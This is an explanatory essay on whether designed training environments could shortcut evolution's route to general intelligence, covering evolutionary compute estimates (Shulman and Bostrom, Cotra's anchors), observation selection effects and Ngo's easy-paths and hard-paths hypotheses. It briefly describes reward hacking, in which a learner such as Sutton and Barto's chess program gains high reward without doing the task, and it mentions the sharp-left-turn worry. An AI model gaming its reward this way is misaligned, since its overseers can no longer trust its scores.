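# Can deliberate environment design shortcut the search for general intelligence?

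## What a shortcut would be, and what a designer would need to know

Environment design is the choice of tasks, worlds, data and scoring rules from which an AI system learns. Interest in it as a route to general intelligence comes largely from a comparison with biology. Natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that selection often works against intelligence because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal dies before it can benefit from what it learns. People who train machines, by contrast, can reward reasoning directly, leave out predators and start the learner on easy problems. Such a design would be a shortcut if it produced a broadly capable system with far less trial and error than evolution needed.

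### The basic terms

A *training environment* is everything outside the learner that determines its feedback: the tasks, the world or data it encounters, and the rule that scores it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe one for a language model (a program that learns to continue text). It consists of a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a request to build a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto count anything the learner cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward.

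*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" in a narrow sense, for the world and its laws, and calls the goal a task, so one maze can host the tasks of finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. A designer looking for a shortcut chooses both the world and the goal, so the wide sense, which covers both, is more useful.

A *search process* is the procedure that changes the learner in response to feedback. In a genetic algorithm, for example, a computer keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, discards the poor ones and copies the good ones with small random changes. The scoring rule in an evolutionary search is called the *fitness function*. It might measure how far a simulated creature travels in ten seconds. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving scores, and the score is called the *reward*.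 For a maze, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, which favours a quick escape.

*General capability* is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the learner never trained on. The contrast in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview with an AI researcher, is with a narrow intelligence that can do one specific task. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, gives the example of humans doing mathematics, which they never evolved to do. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

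*Transfer* occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. For example, a program that has practised only chess puzzles might get better at timetabling exams. Training on one task can also worsen performance on another, which Luo and colleagues call *interference*.

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for two different achievements, which Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish with a shopping example in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. *In-domain generalisation* is success on new tasks of the kind the agent was trained on, as when an agent that learned to shop on Amazon can also shop on eBay. *Cross-domain generalisation* is success on tasks with substantially different rules, tools or goals, as when the shopping agent solves mathematics problems. A shortcut to general intelligence needs cross-domain generalisation, but much of the published evidence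 that reinforcement learning generalises is in-domain, according to Liu and colleagues. An agent that solves mathematics problems after learning to shop may already have been able to solve them, so an experimenter has to compare its scores before and after training to show transfer.

### How feedback turns into ability

In the biologist Richard Lewontin's summary of natural selection, quoted in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' success. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, long-legged wolves catch prey that other wolves would narrowly miss. They leave more cubs, genes for long legs spread, and the cycle repeats in a slightly longer-legged population. The feedback is extremely coarse because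 a wolf's whole life produces a single number, its count of surviving offspring, which doesn't identify the gene that helped.

Language models get most of their early training from *next-token prediction*, a token being a word or a piece of one. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the usual name for this stage, pre-training. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2. If "mat" does come next, the model's *loss*, or penalty, is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. A model that gave it 0.9 would have had a loss of only 0.1. Gradient descent then changes all the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply:

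θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The same thing happens again for an enormous amount of text. Nobody rewards arithmetic as such in this process. But a model that can add will give better odds to whatever follows "17 + 25 =", so learning to add lowers the loss.

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts in a situation, receives a reward and a new situation, and acts again. The search process makes actions that led to high total reward more likely. For language models, Barber and Denain describe a version in which the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards the successful ones. One such algorithm, GRPO, gives each attempt an *advantage*, which Liu and colleagues write as its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation.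 Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason to use a *curriculum*, an ordering of tasks, usually from easier to harder, meant to keep them learnable.

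So a model gets far more feedback from a page of text, which supplies a right answer at every token, than from a long attempt at a task, which may receive only a single pass or fail.

### Search cost, and knowing what to build

A designer might reduce the search by rewarding the wanted ability directly, since much of natural evolution's work appears wasteful for this purpose. Shulman and Bostrom mention the selection that went into the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the lethal mutations that keep recurring. They think it plausible that an artificial selection environment built to favour abstract reasoning and problem-solving would be more efficient than an imitation of nature. The reduction would have to be large, because simply replaying evolution would take a colossal amount of computing.

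The other question is whether the designer can tell which features of an environment produce general rather than narrow ability. This matters a great deal if Ngo's "hard-paths hypothesis" is right and only rare environments lead to general intelligence, and less if his "easy-paths hypothesis" is right and many readily do. Ngo also sees a problem that better graders would not fix. Training always scores the learner on some particular task, so there is no principled way to reward it for doing that task in a way that carries over to very different ones. A designer can add some of those other tasks to the training set, but the same problem remains for the tasks she leaves out.

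Suppose one training run takes an amount of compute C, and the designer's choice of environment has a probability p of producing general ability. If every attempt has the same chance of success, she will need about C/p of compute on average before she succeeds. Direct reward lowers C, and knowing which features matter raises p. If direct reward cuts the compute per run by a factor of a thousand, but only one candidate environment in a thousand works and she chooses at random, she saves nothing. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that she will recognise a success when she gets one.

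The designer could try to avoid the second question by copying everything in the ancestral world, in case it turns out to matter. She would then have to simulate weather, digestion and mud, so not knowing which features matter also increases the computation she needs. Shulman and Bostrom note that requiring complete physical accuracy would make the computation infeasible.

### A planning test that needs no planning

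An invented case shows how the shortened search can go wrong. A designer wants an agent that plans ahead. She builds fifty mazes, shows the agent a map of whichever maze it is in, and uses the reward of −1 per step. The shortest route through each maze takes 20 moves. An agent that works out the route before setting off gets the best possible score, so the setup appears to reward planning directly.

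Unfortunately, a network that memorises a list of moves for each of the fifty training mazes gets the same score as one that plans. One move in one of four directions takes 2 bits to store, so a 20-move route takes 40 bits and all fifty routes take 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. Recognising which maze is which takes a little more, but a neural network with a million parameters can easily store both. The search may well find the memoriser first, because each correct move the network stores can improve its score a little, whereas half a planning algorithm may not improve it at all.

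Suppose that direct reward did cut the search a thousandfold, from a billion attempts to a million. The designer would get her 250 bytes of directions sooner, but an agent following them would still walk into a wall in the fifty-first maze.

The obvious fix is more *task diversity*, which depends on how many different tasks or rules the training distribution contains and how much they differ. If the computer draws a new maze for every attempt, a list of routes is useless. But if all the walls connect to the outer wall, and the exit is there too, the agent can get out by following one wall. This is slower than taking the best route, but in small mazes it may not be much slower, so the agent could settle for it without ever learning to look ahead. If the designer prevents this too, and gets an agent that plans good routes through any maze, the agent has shown in-domain generalisation. The only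 way to find out whether it can also plan a week's cooking is to test it on something other than mazes.

These agents all did the tasks they were given. Designers also worry about *reward hacking*, where a learner gets a high score without doing the task. Sutton and Barto's example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and finds ways to capture them while losing the game. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put soundness first, meaning that a high reward must show that the task was really solved. The maze memoriser meets that standard because it did reach all fifty exits. Even a flawless grader would have passed it, although reaching those exits did not require the ability the designer wanted.

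### Causes and companions

Suppose another team gets a broadly capable agent from an environment with thousands of mazes, rival agents and long episodes. An older environment with few mazes, no rivals and short episodes gave only narrow agents. Nobody can tell from this comparison which feature made the difference, because all the features changed together. This problem, where the effects of features that vary together can't be separated, is called *confounding*. Human evolution is an especially bad case, because our ancestors had everything on Ngo's list of things that may have steered them towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers.

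The standard remedy is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. The team retrains from scratch without the rivals, keeping the mazes, the kind of learner and the amount of training the same. It repeats this several times to see how much the scores vary by chance. If performance on unfamiliar kinds of task reliably falls, the rivals had contributed to it.

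It may not be obvious what made the difference, though, because rivals also make a maze harder and less predictable. Removing them may have removed difficulty along with competition. Ablations can also make a factor that matters look irrelevant. If either the variety of mazes or the presence of rivals would be enough alone, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. The team would have to remove both at once to find out otherwise.

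Biologists cannot do this with the human past, and AI companies can seldom afford to do it at full scale. Much of the evidence about shortcuts is therefore of other kinds.

An estimate of the size of evolution's search, based on numbers of organisms, neurons and generations, can show roughly how much a designer would need to shorten it, but not which parts of it mattered. The estimate is also subject to an *observation selection effect*, because observers exist only on worlds where intelligence evolved. Even a perfect count for Earth would leave out any planets where the same amount of search produced no intelligence.

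A theorem can give certainty, but only under its assumptions. It might show that any agent that does well across some range of tasks must have a particular ability, which would be a good reason to build those tasks. It would not show that gradient descent will find such an agent in a reasonable time, or that a real environment satisfies the assumptions.

Comparisons between animal species use evidence from real evolution over long periods, and they can count against a proposed cause of intelligence if some species had that cause and stayed unintelligent. However, these comparisons are badly confounded, and closely related species are not independent cases because they inherited many of their traits from the same ancestor. Breeding experiments avoid much of this. The experimenter decides which animals reproduce, keeps a comparison line in the same conditions, and can show that selection for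 one trait changed another. But a few dozen generations of breeding can show only the first steps, which may be a poor guide to where millions of years would lead.

In simulated evolution, an experimenter can rerun history with one feature changed and inspect every ancestor. But the simulated worlds are very simple, and the programmer's choices about bodies, mutations and scoring may have determined much of the result in advance. An effect in such a world shows that something is possible, but its size there is a poor guide to how large it would be elsewhere.

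Training experiments on modern learning systems come closest to answering the designer's question, because researchers can change one property of the data or tasks and measure the effect on performance in other tasks. But each result holds for a particular learner, at one scale, on a handful of tests. If the learner is a language model pre-trained on a large part of the internet, it is also unclear whether the new environment created an ability or drew out one the model already had.

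AI companies have trained systems far larger than most outside researchers can afford to train. Their results can show that some combination of model, data and environments reached a given level of performance. But companies usually change all three between releases, often without publishing the details. If a new model is better at everything, outsiders have very little evidence about why.

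## Estimates of how much search evolution did and how much could be saved

A designer who did not know which environments produce intelligence could still, in principle, rerun evolution on a computer. The computation this would take is a rough measure of how much a shortcut could save. Shulman and Bostrom estimated it in 2012, as part of a larger argument about whether human evolution is a reason to expect human-level machine intelligence.

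### Two arguments that start from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. Both start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, doing so was "non-hard" for an evolutionary process. "Non-hard" means roughly that intelligence can develop through a smooth series of improvements, and does so on most planets with life.

The next premise of the *argument from problem difficulty* is that a problem that was not hard for blind selection can't be extremely difficult for engineers. They will therefore probably solve it before long, by whatever method they choose. The comparison between selection and engineers is the argument's weak point, because selection had vastly more trials than any engineer will get. Ingenuity might make up for this, but biology can't provide the evidence that it does. Someone with enough faith in engineers would expect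 them to solve even the problems that defeat blind search, and so wouldn't need the argument.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies on computing power instead. Its extra premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to us. Genetic algorithms would then produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence. Anyone can roughly check the premise about computing speed with arithmetic.

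### Counting neurons

A designer does not have to repeat much of evolution's work, such as inventing the molecules that supply cells with energy, because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the evolution since the first nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. They also count neurons rather than animals, because evaluating the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search. To evaluate a creature's intelligence, the computer probably has to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts.

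There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. This is a high estimate, because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and tiny marine crustaceans gives 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million humans, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, a negligible share of the total.

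To squeeze a billion years into a one-year run, the computer has to simulate these neurons 10^9 times faster than they ran in life. The speed it needs is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (operations per second for one neuron) = 10^34 × (operations per second for one neuron)

The last factor depends on how faithfully the computer has to copy a neuron, and the options differ enormously:

| Neuron model | Operations per second for one neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (operations per second) | Total operations in the run |
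|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons, at its cheapest | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model with many compartments, at its dearest | about 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would allow each simulated neuron only one operation every seventeen minutes.

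Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress would not provide enough computing power holds with the corrected figure, but not clearly with the printed 10^31. The fastest supercomputer of the day, Japan's K computer, managed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would multiply computing power by 10^15, just about enough to reach 10^31. With the corrected figure, it would take about 120 years to reach the bottom of the range and nearly 190 to reach the top.

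These numbers are speeds rather than amounts. FLOPS usually means floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) *per second*, while FLOP usually means a total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals in the table are larger than the speeds by that factor. A machine given ten years could run at a tenth of the speed, but it would still have to do the same number of operations.

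### How much of the work was waste

Copying all of natural selection would make little sense, because early deaths and the energy that intelligence requires often weaken selection for it. Shulman and Bostrom add that weak selection has a compounding effect, since a useful innovation then spreads slowly and delays every later innovation that builds on it.

Selection can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. For example, the vertebrate eye has its nerve fibres in front of the light-sensitive cells, and no series of small improvements will move them behind. A programmer who noticed that a population was stuck could make the search try larger changes for a while. Or she could set a series of intelligence tests that get harder so gradually that the next one is always within reach.

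Besides repeating lethal mutations and contending with parasites, evolution wastes search because it does not use statistical similarities between mutations. Even after a hundred changes to one part of a protein have all been fatal, another change to that part is just as likely to occur.

Shulman and Bostrom also think it plausible that a test could measure an organism's competence with far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take. If one minute of testing were as informative as a thirty-day life, testing would reduce the computation by a factor of 43,200.

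They admit that they have no good basis for estimating the total saving, which could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At the bottom of the corrected range, a saving of 5 orders would still leave 10^29 operations per second, ten trillion times the speed of the K computer, while a saving of 25 would leave 10^9, which an old laptop could do. The calculation is therefore compatible with almost any view of how hard the project would be.

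The savings also require different amounts of knowledge. Leaving out parasites requires little, but designing a smooth series of intelligence tests requires knowing which abilities lead to general intelligence and which are dead ends. So does designing the artificial environment that Shulman and Bostrom propose, which would favour abstract reasoning over fast reflexes or superb eyesight. They point out that AI programs already worked in very abstract settings, such as proving theorems in a symbolic world. But those programs were not generally intelligent, so they show that abstract environments need little computation, not whether such environments are enough to produce general intelligence.

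### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made another estimate in a 2020 draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation training such a system would take. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, one of these, the *evolution anchor*, has a median of about 10^41 operations, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast.

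The figure comes from a short multiplication. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as powerful as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose brain she put at 10^4 operations per second. She assumed about 10^21 such animals alive at any time, and about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons:

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, gives the same inputs and total. Some sources, including Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, give a figure of 10^45, but this does not follow from Cotra's calculation.

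Her total is very close to the 3 × 10^41 in the top row of the table, but the match gives only limited support to either figure, because both calculations multiply roughly today's animal population by roughly the age of nervous systems. They also agree only if the neuron model that needs the least compute is good enough. A more detailed model would raise the total by up to ten orders of magnitude.

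Cotra thought a designer would need less computation than evolution used, for two reasons. One was that natural populations are probably far larger than the search requires. The number of worms in a field depends on how many the field can feed, not on what would produce the most intelligence per operation. The other was that natural selection is noisy. An animal with slightly better genes may well get eaten anyway, whereas a designer can test for the wanted behaviour with much less noise.

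Noise can greatly increase the number of animals needed to detect a gene's benefit. Suppose a gene raises an animal's average number of surviving offspring from 1 to 1.01, while luck makes the actual number vary with a standard deviation of 1. An observer would need about 80,000 animals with the gene and 80,000 without it to make the difference in averages twice its standard error. The number needed grows with the square of the noise, so a test with a tenth of the noise would need about 800 of each.

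Cotra's *lifetime anchor* takes the computation that one human brain performs while growing up, and after adjustments its median is about 10^28 operations. This is thirteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, and the difference is in some sense the computation evolution used to produce whatever a newborn gets from its genes. Between the two, at about 10^33, is the *genome anchor*, which Epoch AI describes as using gradients instead of blind mutation to search for something like the genome. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

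According to figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training by about a factor of three a year, whereas Cotra had expected about 1.3. At that rate, a saving of five orders of magnitude would take about ten years, and a saving of twenty-five would take more than fifty. But the rate measures improvement over earlier AI systems, and nobody has measured how either newer or earlier systems compare with natural selection. It also does not isolate any gain from the choice of environment.

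### What a world would cost

All of these estimates count only the computation done by brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so anyone who reruns evolution has to compute the stimuli too. To train AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, and Sempere estimated that even the video game Minecraft needs only about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. Simulating a whole planet with a working atmosphere could be far beyond any existing supercomputer. He did not know how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

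Cotra's report already contained a partial answer. If a model learns from text or pictures, its environment is a stream of symbols that takes very little computation to supply. In video games, as she understood it, the game and the program playing it needed roughly similar amounts of computation. Simulating the environment would then roughly double the total, which hardly matters in an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million. She also thought some abstract mathematical environments might take little computation to run and still be rich enough to train a very intelligent system, though she was not confident of this.

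In the forum discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter estimated how much computation could go towards simulating the whole planet. Cotra's brains use 10^25 operations per second of simulated time, so spending another 4 × 10^24 on their environment would barely change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, which leaves roughly 10^10 operations per second for each square metre. A ten-by-ten-metre plot would get 10^12, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation.

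Cotra's estimate of 10^21 animals, mostly worms, averages two million per square metre, so a graphics card covering 100 square metres would have to simulate the surroundings of 200 million animals. That leaves about 5,000 operations per second to simulate what each worm touches, smells and eats, half of what she allowed for its brain. The commenter calculated that giving each worm 10^11 operations per second for its surroundings would add seven orders of magnitude to the total.

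The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much, and preferred to allot one graphics card to each human-sized animal, which the budget easily covers. This may well be right, but the computing power needed depends on which parts of the ancestral world drove the evolution of intelligence, and the designer doesn't know that. Sempere also worried that even a very large number of chips might take a very long time to finish, because animals, air and water move between plots and so the plots have to keep exchanging information.

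In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, but gave up after about twenty hours. They found it hard to say how the computation grows as more things in the simulation interact. They also noticed that their question had changed. They were speculating about the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, whereas the anchor was meant to measure what evolution actually took. The estimates they collected from other people range from an amount too small to affect the total to 10^60 operations, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

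Ahuja and Schmidt then used energy to put an upper limit on the total. Ege Erdil had estimated 10^45 operations by converting the sunlight that reached the Earth into computation at the highest efficiency physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt argued that nothing in nature is likely to have come near that efficiency. They got 6 × 10^40 using the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of a human body, both slightly less than Cotra's figure. These are reasonable limits on how much brain-like computing the Earth's energy could have supported. They don't limit the computation needed to simulate the Earth, because a computer may need billions of operations to calculate the path of a falling raindrop.

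Shulman and Bostrom considered and rejected the idea of building robots and letting them evolve in the real world, where physics would not have to be simulated. Robots large enough to see would have to live in real time, and important developments might take millions of years.

### Planets where intelligence never evolved

Every figure so far is for a single successful run. If only one in a thousand planets with Earth's advantages produced intelligence, a designer copying the process would have to simulate about a thousand planets to get a result, and 10^41 operations would become 10^44. Shulman and Bostrom consider a much worse possibility, which they call Hard Intelligence, where the odds are 1 in 10^1000. Our existence does not rule this out, because of the observation selection effect. This possibility could undermine both arguments from evolution, since both assume that intelligence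 was non-hard.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, you also count your existence as evidence for tails, by a factor of a hundred, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

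The Self-Indication Assumption implies that intelligence is almost certainly easy to evolve, because there would then be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. This conclusion would hold even if the rest of the evidence favored the opposite by a trillion trillion to one, which many people would take as a sign that something is wrong with the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the mere fact that we evolved is not evidence either way, because all evolved observers find that they evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

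The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, so intelligence in other lineages provides further evidence about how hard it is to evolve. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us. These separate origins count against the idea that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals took extraordinary luck.

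In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that it leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or the last stretch from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the wormlike ancestor may have happened to have a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend, which all its intelligent descendants inherited. The fact that no other species has reached our level does little to settle the question, since the first to do so may well prevent the rest.

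The timing of evolution is another kind of evidence, and at first it looks discouraging. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which will be habitable for perhaps five and a half billion. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be quite a coincidence if the typical time were close to Earth's habitable lifetime, which depends on the Sun. This leaves the possibility that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we were lucky.

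But the same facts limit the kind of luck involved. The economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, where some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. We hear only about the attempts that succeed within the hour. In those attempts, every hard lock takes about the same time on average, even one that would normally take a million years, and the time left over at the end is about the same too. So we can infer very little from the timings about how hard each lock was, but if a lot of time is left over, there can't have been many hard ones.

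A *hard step* in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so the share of successful planets that finish within a fraction f of the available time is f^n. If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, intelligence appeared after about 80 per cent of the available time. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7 or 21 per cent of successful planets would be at least as early, which is the figure Hanson gives. With twenty, the share would be about 1 per cent, and with a hundred, two in ten billion.

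So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees'. The model also makes it unlikely that luck sped up evolution evenly throughout, but it puts no limit on how improbable a single step can be. Shulman and Bostrom concede another gap in the method. If simple nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop further and keeps out rivals, then most planets will fail to evolve intelligence and Earth's timing won't show it.

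Where evolution got lucky matters a great deal to a designer. She can ignore luck in producing the first cells, because she isn't building cells, but if evolution was lucky in producing some property of early neurons that artificial ones lack, she has a serious problem and may not know it. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction by Erdil of up to six orders of magnitude for selection effects, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47. Such a correction can't be much more reliable than its assumptions about observers.

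### Is evolution the right comparison?

Quintin Pope makes a more basic objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly leap in ability during training, as humans did once they had culture, while the methods for keeping them safe fail. He thinks the human leap had a cause that AI training doesn't share.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, while the genes of the species change only very slightly each generation. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion steps of learning over a twenty-year generation for each step of evolution. Culture allowed people to pass some of what they had learned to their children. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced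 about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI developers put most of their computing into training a single large model and keep the result, rather than throwing away a billion steps of learning in order to take one. Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of how fast AI will develop, not even as an "illustrative example".

If Pope is right about the mechanism, the evolution anchor is a very poor prediction. Nearly all of Cotra's 10^41 operations took place in brains whose learning was lost at death, and there is no reason why gradient descent should need the same number. But people also use the anchor as an upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, treats it as an extreme milestone at the high end of what might be necessary, which AI developers will probably be able to afford this century. Karnofsky was not answering Pope, but Pope's argument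 doesn't undermine this use of the anchor. If evolution produced general intelligence while discarding almost everything brains learned, a less wasteful process ought to need fewer operations.

This reply holds only as far as the limit does. As described above, the 10^41 estimate omits the computation needed to simulate the environment, and it counts the one planet where evolution succeeded but not the unknown number where it failed. Even so, Pope's conclusion is too broad. A difference in mechanism can undermine an inference about the *speed* of progress, but evolution can still be evidence that general intelligence is possible and that particular abilities can evolve more than once.

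Pope also attributes the breadth of human ability to generations of people adding to what the next generation could learn from, rather than to a small change in the brain. He describes this as a growing store of training data, part of which we call science. If he is right, a designer who wants breadth should worry less about savannahs and predators and more about how much accumulated knowledge the learner gets to see. In support, he says that the brain's architecture changed very little during the period when culture took off. We can therefore compare similar learners with different data, which is about the closest thing to an ablation that human history offers. This comparison does not show how much a different kind of learner would have learned from the same culture.

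## Arguments and theorems about which environments favour general intelligence

Richard Ngo's 2020 post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* discusses how likely an environment chosen by a designer is to produce general intelligence. This is similar to asking what fraction of planets with life produce intelligence, which nobody knows. The post introduced the easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses.

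Ngo asks how much generally intelligent systems outperform narrow ones in a given environment, and how smooth the path to such a system is. He pictures a landscape in which each point is one setting of a model's parameters and the height is its loss. General intelligence may lie in the deepest valley, but gradient descent follows only the local slope downhill, so it may stop in a shallower valley where the model has a few narrow skills.

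If the hard-paths hypothesis is right, there are few environments where general intelligence is a very good solution and training can readily reach it, even among elaborate ones with many separate tasks. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best solution in most environments, because gradient descent might lead to a different solution.

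### Chess, Go and StarCraft

Ngo takes the hard-paths hypothesis seriously mainly because AI researchers have repeatedly chosen tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft, and then built programs that mastered each game but could do nothing else. Ngo attributes this to neural networks being very good at doing exactly what they are rewarded for, and notes that large ones can memorise even random feedback. He thinks anyone who claims to have found tasks that require general intelligence should explain why they aren't making the same mistake.

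This is good evidence against trusting intuition about a single task, but much weaker evidence about large collections of tasks, because each of these games has one set of rules and one goal. Since any collection will leave out most of the tasks a general system should do, Ngo also considered *regularisation*, which covers methods that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large parameters. He expected it to help, but thought researchers understood little about whether methods that stop a model memorising its examples also help it perform well on very different tasks.

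### Large brains for every animal

The observation selection effect makes human evolution weak evidence against Ngo's view, even though nobody designed the environment in which humans became intelligent. He therefore proposes a thought experiment about other animals. Every species gets as many neurons as a human, with no increase in weight, size or energy use. Their bodies stay the same while their brains evolve for a hundred million years or so. If easy-path environments are common, many species should become generally intelligent.

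Ngo expects that most animals would not get as far as advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Many are too solitary for selection to favour communication, and many can't handle complex tools. Others might soon become so good at exploiting their neighbours that more intelligence would bring them little benefit.

This is a guess about an experiment nobody can run, and the set-up makes failure more likely, because a dolphin in Ngo's experiment has to keep its flippers, whereas our ancestors' hands and throats changed along with their brains. Even success in many species would not settle the question for AI, as Ngo points out, because all these animals share some history with us. For example, sexual selection is ancient and may be necessary. The small capacity of DNA may also be necessary, since it could act as a regulariser by leaving no room for a long list of narrow tricks. An artificial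 environment would have neither by default.

### Ten switches

Ngo lists ten features that may have steered our ancestors towards general intelligence: large groups, energy-rich meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the benefits of catching people who break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. He argues that if all of these had to combine in just the right way, a designer will find it hard to build something equivalent.

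It is hard to tell from human history which features of an environment general intelligence requires. If there are ten candidate features, each either present or absent, they can be combined in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and human history covers only one, with all ten present. That single success is compatible with all 1,024 combinations working, and also with only that one working.

If each of the ten features added a fixed amount to the result, and chance played no part, a designer could measure all the effects in 11 runs, one with every feature on and ten with a single feature off. If pairs of features also interacted, she would need at least 45 more runs, one for each pair, bringing the total to 56. If every combination could have its own effect, she would need to run all 1,024.

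Suppose a designer can turn each of ten features of an environment on or off, which gives 1,024 possible settings. She probably can't start with all ten on, since that means simulating much of the ancestral world, so she starts with a bare environment and adds features. If five particular features are necessary and together sufficient, 32 settings work, and a random choice has a reasonable 1 in 32 chance of success. But all 386 settings with fewer than five features fail, and if she tests only whether general intelligence appeared, she cannot tell a setting that lacks one necessary feature from one that lacks all five. If all ten features are necessary, she will need about 500 random attempts on average, even if she never repeats one.

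Real environmental features come in degrees, and Ngo thinks there are probably many he left out. Even twenty features, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations. One commenter asked anyone who found out which features matter not to publicise it, saying it would help people build powerful AI more than it would help them make it safe. Ngo thought people should need a strong reason for secrecy, but he would keep quiet about a trick that made random environments much easier to generate.

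### Are environments really the problem?

Another commenter thought Ngo was wrong to treat a shortage of environments as the bottleneck. Progress on Go had not been held back by the lack of a program that implemented the rules, and agents still struggled with existing Atari games, so they hardly needed new ones. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced less than two months before the post, did not get through all its training text even once.

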